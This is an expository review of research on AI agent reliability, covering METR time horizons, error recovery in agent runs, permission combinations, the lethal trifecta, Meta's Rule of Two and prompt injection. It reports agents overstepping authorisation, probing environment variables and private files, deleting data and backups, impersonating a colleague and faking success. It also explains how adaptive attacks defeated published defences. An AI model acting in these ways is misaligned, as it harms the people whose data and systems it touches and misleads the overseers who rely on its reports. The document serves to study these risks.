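The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its analysis, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that there are few very long tasks and that the times humans would take on them are more often guesses. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut this model's horizon by 40% but made little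 difference for most other models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks remained unsolved to distinguish the best agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are also a weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating these times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This makes sense because if every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

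Progress would be faster than the chart shows if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, making recent horizons too low compared with older ones, because recent horizons depend most on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

Two other biases skew the time estimates in opposite directions. METR averages only successful attempts, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who struggled longest are often left out. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, so they probably take longer than a professional who already knows it. A "two-hour" task may take well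 under two hours for the employee whom the agent is supposed to replace.

### Work that no program can grade

METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

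A likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show.

METR's older tasks contain little of this kind of work. METR rated each task on 16 "messiness" factors. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task had 3.2 of these factors and none had more than eight. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

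Results from real workplaces suggest the gap is large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

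Those ratios probably overstate the problem. The 26.7 hours was estimated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, and when Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone. If 15% are, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls sharply even if it is very good at the tasks that can be done. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than thirtyfold, and anyone who sets an agent's workload by the benchmark can expect more failures than the benchmark results suggest.

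The gap matters for harm as well as success, because an automatic check probably can't catch errors in work that a program can't score. So two terms of the formula, the chance of an error and the chance that nobody stops it, are likely to be high on the same tasks.

### Does failure set in at a particular length?

METR's curves fall gradually, but they don't rule out sharp drops for particular kinds of task. In the example above, success falls from 80% to 20% as tasks get 16 times longer. A logistic curve is smooth by assumption, and this one pools many unlike tasks. If success on each kind of task dropped sharply at a different length, anywhere from minutes to days, the pooled curve would look just as gradual.

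Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They used item-response theory, a method from school testing, to jointly estimate the abilities of AI systems and the difficulty of METR's tasks, based on which systems succeeded at which tasks. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the relationship was close to a straight line, with no sudden jump in difficulty up to the longest tasks of about 30 hours. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, mainly for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the two curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents.

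The flat stretch can make an agent's steady improvement look like a jump in ability followed by a slowdown. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be more flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, and a steep one would make a modest increase in task length much riskier than expected from the existing data.

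Over the same stretch, fifteen times as much human work adds almost no difficulty, which is evidence that length alone doesn't make agents fail. The link between human time and AI success is even weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on video-understanding tasks, where human time barely predicted whether an AI would succeed. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

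In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for breaking points directly. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 online, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 steps to do it. They lengthened tasks in two ways. For operating systems and databases, they inserted extra required steps, such as a permission check or another filter. For websites and simulated robots, they joined several separate tasks into one.

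One benchmark study collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude and found no common breaking point. A robot agent that reliably moved a single block could fail completely when the task needed three steps in a row, while web agents coped well with a similar number of steps. As tasks got longer, the main causes of failure became planning mistakes and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint from the original instruction. A language model assigned these causes, and it agreed well with human experts on a pilot set of 40 runs (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts agreed less well with one another, at 0.61, so the exact boundaries between the causes are debatable.

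Wang, Bai and colleagues explain the decline partly by small errors that compound from step to step. But compounding can't account for the robot's results. If it got each step right 95% of the time, it would complete all three steps 86% of the time. To fall below 5%, it would have to get each step wrong more than 60% of the time. The three-step task must have been harder than three single steps, perhaps because the robot had to put them in the right order. The benchmark can't isolate the cause because it lengthens tasks by adding subgoals and decisions, which also makes them more complex.

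A fairer test of length would combine several tasks into one and compare an agent's success rate on the combined task with its success rates on the separate ones. An agent that completes each of three separate tasks 90% of the time should complete all three 73% of the time. Any shortfall would come from having to keep track of them together.

The study does suggest that failure can be abrupt for one kind of work even when the average over many kinds is smooth. Someone who runs one agent on one job should therefore be wary of relying on METR's smooth curve. But the abrupt failures in the study are failures to finish a task, and the harm they cause varies enormously. The study's examples of planning errors include an agent that cited a low-rated comment as the most popular one because it had not changed the sort order, and another that deleted a database backup before it had finished moving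 the data, which left no way to recover.

### A million steps without an error

Length alone does not make an agent fail. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps in a row without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

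Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call to a small language model, which received the strategy and the current state of the puzzle but not the earlier moves. For every move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that overlong answers are more likely to be wrong.

The arithmetic shows why voting works so well. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, the answers are independent, and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is

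1/(1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ)

If one answer in 500 is wrong, a system that accepts the first answer has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring one answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99%. The number of steps is the same in each case, so this threshold in completion comes from how strictly the system checks each step.

The result depends on conditions that much office work doesn't meet. Each move has one right answer, the current state contains everything needed to find it, and the model doesn't have to invent the plan. The votes must also be mostly independent, because if the model usually gets a move wrong, voting makes that mistake more likely. METR found that agents fail some tasks every time, which suggests that repeated errors would be a serious obstacle in other kinds of work. A shop could have several model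 calls vote on whether an invoice is overdue, but voting won't help if the ledger is wrong or if every call interprets the contract incorrectly in the same way.

Together, the puzzle and the flat stretch in METR's data make it more likely that agents fail on long tasks because those tasks tend to contain harder decisions and more to remember. If so, task length is a rough measure of difficulty and a poor basis for a safety limit unless the kind of work stays the same.

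### Better agents, more delegation

An agent with a longer horizon should fail less often at any given task. It may still cause more total harm, because people give better agents more to do.

Suppose a firm gives 100 one-hour jobs a month to an agent with a two-hour horizon, and each doubling of task length halves the agent's odds of success, as before. The agent fails a third of the jobs. If staff miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure does €500 of damage, the expected harm is about €1,700 a month. The firm then switches to an agent with an eight-hour horizon, which fails only one job in nine, and expected harm falls to about €560. But if the firm also increases the number of jobs to 400 a month, expected harm rises to about €2,200. That is a third more than with the first agent, even though harm per job is two thirds lower. With these figures, switching agents raises total harm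 whenever the number of jobs more than triples.

The firm could instead give the new agent longer jobs. It would fail a third of four-hour jobs, just as the old agent would fail a third of one-hour jobs, and in a longer job it may well touch more files and accounts before anyone notices a problem. Staff used to good results may also check less. If they missed two failures in ten instead of one, the harm from the 400 one-hour jobs would double to about €4,400.

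In all of these cases, harm changes smoothly as the horizon grows if people adjust their use of the agent gradually, but they may not. A manager could reasonably refuse to delegate a type of job until an agent completes 90% of such jobs, and then delegate all of them at once. In this example, an agent reaches 90% on one-hour jobs when its horizon reaches nine hours. At that point, a tiny improvement in the agent would raise the expected harm from 400 such jobs from zero to €2,000 a month.

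## What happens in a run after the first mistake?

Whether mistakes pile up over a long run depends on how well the agent recovers from them. Several research groups have examined recorded runs of real agents step by step. Most of their evidence concerns failed tasks, but one study also looked for damage.

### How often agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs. Agents tried to fix reported bugs in real software projects in 565 runs, carried out tasks by typing commands into a terminal (which the paper calls computer use) in 1,851, and analysed biological data in 102. Most of the agents ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

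A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that changed something (just reading a file didn't count), the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from a solution. Two people independently marked the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed fairly well on which step it was (a chance-corrected score of 0.73). For the software and computer-use runs, the researchers also checked labels from earlier datasets for all the remaining steps. Language models sorted the mistakes into types but did not decide which steps were mistakes.

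Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software but 19% in computer use. Computer use accounted for about three quarters of the runs with a mistake, so the overall rate mostly reflects that domain.

Software agents recovered from mistakes more often than computer-use agents, but not because they were better at noticing them. They overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, whereas computer-use agents usually noticed it. Noticing made almost no difference to recovery in either domain. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time if they had and 16% if they hadn't.

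Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. A failing test in a software project exposes an error, and a passing test confirms the fix, even if the agent never identified what it did wrong. Terminal tasks give less of this feedback, so an agent may detect an error but be unable to tell whether it has fixed it. The agent that chases a shop's unpaid invoices would probably have the same problem, because a ledger doesn't flag a payment recorded under the wrong customer's name.

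The paper's percentages imply that agents solved roughly three quarters of the software runs in which annotators marked no mistake, barely more than the 72% they solved after a mistake. In computer use, they solved about half of the runs with no marked mistake, against 19% after a mistake. The lower success after a mistake may partly reflect harder tasks, and Rahman and colleagues call their recovery figures and the contrast between domains "directional" because the samples are small.

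Annotators found no first mistake in about 43% of failed runs. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, but some of the runs may contain a mistake that the annotators missed.

### A steeper line, not an explosion

Mistakes come in clusters. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Many of the later mistakes resulted from earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejected, made up 45% of all mistakes, and a language model traced about two thirds of these actions to a previous error.

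The calculation below uses the two-state model to work out what these rates imply for longer runs, which Rahman and colleagues don't do. In that model, a step's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a spell of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
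| Calculated long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Increase over a run without persistence | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| Share of steps labelled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |

In a run of 100 steps, the persistence of mistakes raises the expected number of wrong steps from 3 to about 5 in software, and from about 5 to about 11 in computer use. Doubling the length of the run doubles these numbers, so persistence makes wrong steps accumulate faster, but still at a steady rate. If software agents never corrected their mistakes, about 69 of the first 100 steps would be wrong.

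The close match between the calculated and labelled shares confirms the arithmetic but not the two-state model, because the share of wrong steps in any long record has to be close to what the formula gives, whatever causes the mistakes. The line may also bend upwards. A language model classed 58% of the mistakes in the first third of failed runs as fresh errors, but only 39% in the last third, whereas under the two-state model that share would settle within a few steps.

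A step can be correct in itself but rely on an earlier mistake. About 84% of failed runs in software and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. If the shop's agent misfiles a payment and then correctly writes 50 reminders from the faulty ledger, annotators might mark only one wrong step. The straight line therefore describes the number of bad decisions without measuring their consequences.

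### Do mistakes cause more mistakes, or are some tasks just hard?

Hard tasks can produce clusters of mistakes even if no mistake affects the next step. Suppose that 92% of steps belong to easy tasks, where 1% of steps are wrong, and 8% belong to hard tasks, where half are wrong. A step would then be wrong 41% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one, because most wrong steps come from hard tasks. These rates almost exactly match the software figures, even though the example includes no persistence.

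Mistakes seem to be concentrated in some of the real computer-use runs, as they would be if some tasks were much harder or some agents much weaker. If every run had faced the same 5.3% risk at each step until its first mistake, fewer than one in five runs of average length would have been free of mistakes, but annotators found none in 55% of the runs. Differences in run length explain some of this gap.

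People who build programs to predict whether a run will fail face the same difficulty. They usually report how often a predictor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where guessing would score 50%. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor that used only an agent's failure rate on each task. It scored up to 94.5% across all tasks, but exactly 50% when both runs were attempts at the same task. Predictors that used the early part of a run scored only 50% to 55% on same-task comparisons, though the signal grew stronger later in the run. A run that seems to be going wrong early may therefore just be an ordinary attempt at a hard task.

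Experiments that plant a mistake avoid this problem because the task stays the same. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier answers, accuracy dropped, as it had when the model's own mistakes accumulated, and larger models were just as susceptible. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that reasoning before answering removes the effect, at least on this simple test of looking up and adding numbers.

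In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) compared pairs of runs on everyday requests such as checking the weather or booking an appointment. In one run of each pair, software altered a detail in the agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, so one early mistake cut the number of correct runs by nearly half. The models were old and the tools simulated, but the planted mistake was the only deliberate difference between the runs.

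Mistakes do lead to more mistakes, but hard tasks also cause some of the clustering, so the factors of 1.6 and 2.1 probably overstate how many wrong steps persistence adds.

### Evidence that agents don't use

Agents often fail even after receiving information that could have corrected them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced where the error entered in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The error was usually a wrong decision or an invented fact, and it entered a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

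The agents usually didn't mention the contrary evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. In one case, an agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the error. A new plan typically changed the agent's next action but not the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form. Restoring an earlier snapshot would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the restored plan would often have contained the same fault.

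Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with it. Human annotators had previously marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. Claude and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions, so some disagreement is expected.

Because every run in the sample failed, we can't tell from the 88% how often agents use contrary evidence in time to succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,184 failed terminal runs with 610 successful ones. Visible signs of error appeared in 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones. Among runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 37% of the failed runs and 92% of the successful ones. The people who made the final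 decision on these labels could see how each run ended, which may have influenced them. The study also shares a source of runs with Rahman and colleagues' study, so the two are not independent.

### Is the first mistake a point of no return?

The first uncorrected mistake in a run would be a threshold if the chance of success collapsed after it. Many mistakes are not fatal. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. Agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps.

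This result is more encouraging than the 30.5% of Rahman and colleagues, partly because Duan and colleagues count it as recovery when the agent repairs the error, while Rahman and colleagues count it when the agent completes the task. In the desktop and web runs, agents completed 60% of tasks when they had repaired every error, but only about 20% when they had repaired some or none.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested for a threshold directly. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored the files to their state at successive steps, and let the agent continue from each point many times. The share of those attempts that succeeded gave the chance of success at that step. The agent was able to solve all the tasks involved, having succeeded in two to six of eight attempts at each.

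In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the total loss in the chance of success came from a single drop. In the other 30, the chance fell more gradually, over several steps. A weaker agent showed the same pattern, with 20 sudden failures and 40 gradual ones. The split between sudden and gradual failures is approximate, because the one-half cutoff is a convention and the method identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time in simulations.

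The decisive step was usually unremarkable, and in 81% of cases it only read information. It came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run, a search for a file led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its measured chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero before it had changed anything.

This is a problem for studies that rely on labels. Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake excludes passive reading, so a label may come after the agent has lost the task. When Shen and colleagues asked AI judges to mark first mistakes under this definition, the judges picked 95 different steps, and at 64 of them the chance of success didn't drop. A human annotator did only slightly better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested.

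After the decisive step, a median of six more steps passed before the chance of success was reliably below 15%, so that step was not quite a point of no return. Zhao and colleagues report a median of only one step between the decisive error and the point at which recovery became impossible. But they judged this in hindsight from runs that had all failed, without testing whether the agent could still have recovered. The repeated continuations are therefore stronger evidence about whether there is a threshold.

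So the first visible mistake is usually not a threshold, but about a third of these failures did have a sudden drop. The drop came at a different step in each run, so someone who deployed the agent on hundreds of tasks would see only a gradual decline and couldn't place a checkpoint just before the drop by counting steps.

### Damage in runs that pass

A threshold in the chance of success may not be a threshold in harm. The runs that Wang and colleagues annotated provide almost no evidence about harm, since in 92 of the 95 the agent touched no system that anyone else used. Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for safety, including those scored as solved. Their main AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, or about one for every 39 runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19),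 deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run still scored as solved. One AI judge found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of the solved runs and another found one in 14, so any estimate of the rate is uncertain.

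More than half of the unsafe actions (54%) were at steps that counted as correct, so the number of wrong steps is a poor guide to harm. A run can also have many wrong steps that do little harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The lasting damage came from the single action of renaming the account, while the 81 turns of waiting wasted time.

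Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was deleting files or freeing other resources to keep going. Late steps may be more dangerous than early ones, or long runs may simply offer more opportunities for damage. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often unsafe actions occurred per step at different points in a run, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

Getting stuck may be a more important turning point for harm than the first mistake. In coding tasks that blocked every legitimate fix, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that agents made unsafe requests, such as guessing a password, only after they had seen enough evidence that they were blocked. Zhao and colleagues found that agents faked success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the faking began at or after the point where annotators judged recovery impossible. A stuck agent may therefore be more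 likely to act unsafely and, if it reports success, less likely to be stopped.

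## Does harm jump when an agent is given more permissions?

Each extra step gives an agent one more chance to make a mistake. An extra permission may not cause any new mistakes, but it can make the ones the agent already makes far more harmful. How much more harmful depends on what the agent could already reach, so nobody can work it out from the new permission alone.

### Permissions that are worse together

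Suppose a small software company asks an agent to tidy up its databases. At first, the agent can change only a test database, which would cost $2,000 to rebuild. The company then lets it change the production database too, which customers use. If the agent wiped that database, staff could restore it from separate backups, but the company would lose $20,000 in work and sales. Finally, the company lets the agent delete old backups. The agent could now destroy the data and every copy of it, at a cost of $1,000,000. These figures are invented.

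| What the agent can delete | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Test database | $2,000 |
| Test and production databases | $20,000 |
| Test database and backups | $5,000 |
| Test database, production database and backups | $1,000,000 |

The last permission multiplies the worst loss by fifty, but access to the backups isn't especially dangerous in itself. If the agent could delete the backups but not the production database, staff would make new backups. If the company had granted access to the backups second and the production database third, the jump would have come with the production database.

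This makes permissions hard to review one at a time. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of them and 1,140 groups of three, any of which could be the harmful one. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) improves on counting tools by weighting them, so that a high-risk tool with irreversible effects counts four times as much as a medium-risk one with reversible effects. But it still adds the weights, and a sum of separate weights can't represent two permissions that do little harm separately but severe harm together.

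The worst possible loss can jump without a similar jump in expected harm. Suppose the agent wipes the production database in one run in 1,000, for an expected harm of $20 per run. If the same mistake also wipes the backups, expected harm rises to $1,000 per run. If wiping the backups takes a second, unrelated mistake that is just as rare, both happen in only one run in a million, which adds about $1 per run. Whether expected harm jumps therefore depends on whether a single cause can do both kinds of damage. It often could, because an agent that has mistaken the production system for the test system may well make the same mistake about the backups.

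### Access that nobody granted

An agent's reach includes whatever it can obtain during a run. Suppose a company withholds its production database and backups from the agent, and means to keep the two systems separate, but gives the agent a folder of old scripts, one of which contains an administrator's password for both. Under the permissions the company granted, the worst loss is $2,000. Once the agent finds and uses the password, it can access both systems, and the worst loss rises to $1,000,000.

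Agents sometimes look around in this way. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that only had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. The agent listed the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. It also searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

Within a single run, the worst possible loss jumps when the agent finds the password. That step varies from run to run, so average harm across many runs still rises smoothly with run length. Shorter runs would make the discovery less likely, but removing the password from the folder would prevent it.

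### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known security rules for agents are about combinations of capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it out.

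Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content for a model to follow, works because a language model receives its user's request and the email or web page it is reading as one sequence of tokens. It can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the email or page. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) adds that an attacker can forge any label in the sequence that shows where a passage came from. Training can therefore make attacks succeed less often, but it can't guarantee that they fail.

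Taking away any one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft, because the attacker needs untrusted content to deliver instructions to the agent, private data to steal, and an outside channel to get the data out. The risk therefore jumps from roughly zero to substantial when the agent gains the third capability, which is a true threshold. But one permission can supply all three. A mailbox contains private data, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send messages from it. The agent that chases a shop's unpaid invoices by email would therefore be past the threshold from the start.

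Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta argues that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, it should be supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or have a person approve any message to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

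Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and its researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters, so an agent without that property can change things only somewhere isolated. His reply answers the objection, but someone must then judge correctly which systems matter and whether the agent is really cut off from them, and could get this wrong by overlooking a password in an old script.

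The rule also offers little protection against accidents, so an agent can be on the safe side of the threshold for attacks but well past the one for accidents. The database agent could satisfy the rule by reading only the company's own files and still be able to delete both the production database and the backups. Meta lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule doesn't solve.

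Better defences may have made the rules less necessary. In August 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve them. An Anthropic employee joked that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, hoped the trifecta had been defeated but wanted more independent confirmation.

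That caution seems right, because earlier defences looked just as strong at first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting attacks to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

If Anthropic's result holds up, adding the third capability would still make theft possible, but expected harm would jump much less. If a data theft would cost a company $1,000,000, the expected cost of an attack is $300,000 when it works 30% of the time and $100 when it works once in 10,000 attempts.

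Willison advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. This limits the loss from accidents as well as attacks.

### Experiments on combinations

The arguments for these rules are mostly logical, but a few experiments have tested combinations of conditions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models while switching three conditions on and off: pressure to reach a goal, degraded information about the agent's limits, and an available unsafe action, such as granting someone a privileged role.

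Agents crossed the boundary in 9.33% of runs when an unsafe action was available and the limits were intact. They never crossed it when the limits were degraded but no unsafe action was available. When the limits were degraded and an unsafe action was available, they crossed it in 55% of runs, about six times the sum of the two separate effects. Goal pressure made comparatively little difference.

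This is good evidence that a permission can be fairly safe in one situation and dangerous in another. It also suggests how longer tasks and broader permissions could make each other riskier, since agents on longer tasks sometimes forget a constraint from their original instructions. But the experiment measured overstepping, meaning actions the user hadn't authorised, rather than the damage that followed. Each condition was also either on or off, so the results can't show how sharply the risk would rise in between.

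Removing a permission can eliminate one kind of attack and leave another. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes 500 attack trials on a redesigned application that writes medical reports. The redesign stopped attacks that needed capabilities it withheld. Attacks that planted false information still worked 10% of the time when it was in reference documents, down from 31%, and 25% of the time when it was in data fields, down from 42%. These attacks worked within the agent's proper task, so the agent needed no extra access to do harm.

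Telling an agent not to use a permission is a much weaker safeguard than taking the permission away. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, agents took an explicitly prohibited action in 12.9% of trials. Most of these violations came from one scenario, in which agents deleted backups in 46.1% of trials. The rate across the other four scenarios with a rule was 4.6%. Agents broke the rule most often when the forbidden action looked like ordinary maintenance, and almost never waived a security check or deleted logs. The study didn't run the same scenario with and without its rule, so it can't show how much the rules helped. Still, the software company would be unwise to give its agent access to the backups and rely on an instruction not to delete them.

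### How often do agents overstep?

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and turned them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, finance and healthcare. Each task specified what the user asked for, what would count as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. The agent could take those actions in the test environment, but never needed them to complete the task. A simulated user answered the agent's questions.

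Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of these runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across set-ups, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. An AI judge identified the oversteps, and a human annotator agreed with it on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

When agents overstepped, the cause was often an ordinary difficulty rather than an attack. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of matched tasks. In one version, the agent encountered a malicious instruction, and in the other an innocent pressure, such as a vague request or an authorised route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under innocent pressure and 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions. This may be because developers train models more to resist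 attacks and harmful requests than to stay within the limits of ordinary ones. The malicious instructions were also written in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the agent might succeed more often.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But the researchers did not assign which agents would consult the user, so consulting may not have caused the difference. For example, agents might consult the user more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see.

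The timing of the questions also makes it harder to conclude that asking prevents overstepping. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, the first question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Counting only earlier questions would widen the gap, but the comparison would be unfair because an agent that oversteps immediately has no chance to ask first.

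Overstepping seems to be concentrated in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each set-up, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% risk of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. METR found a similar pattern in failed tasks.

These rates count unauthorised actions, whether or not they do damage. An agent asked to suggest emails for deletion oversteps if it deletes them itself, even if they were all junk. Of the oversteps, 36.6% came in tasks where the unauthorised action would do no direct harm. In 91 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when overstepping would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So the prospect of harm did little to deter agents, but the study didn't measure how large the harm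 would have been.

### Why agents choose broader access

Agents sometimes use powerful tools when weaker ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

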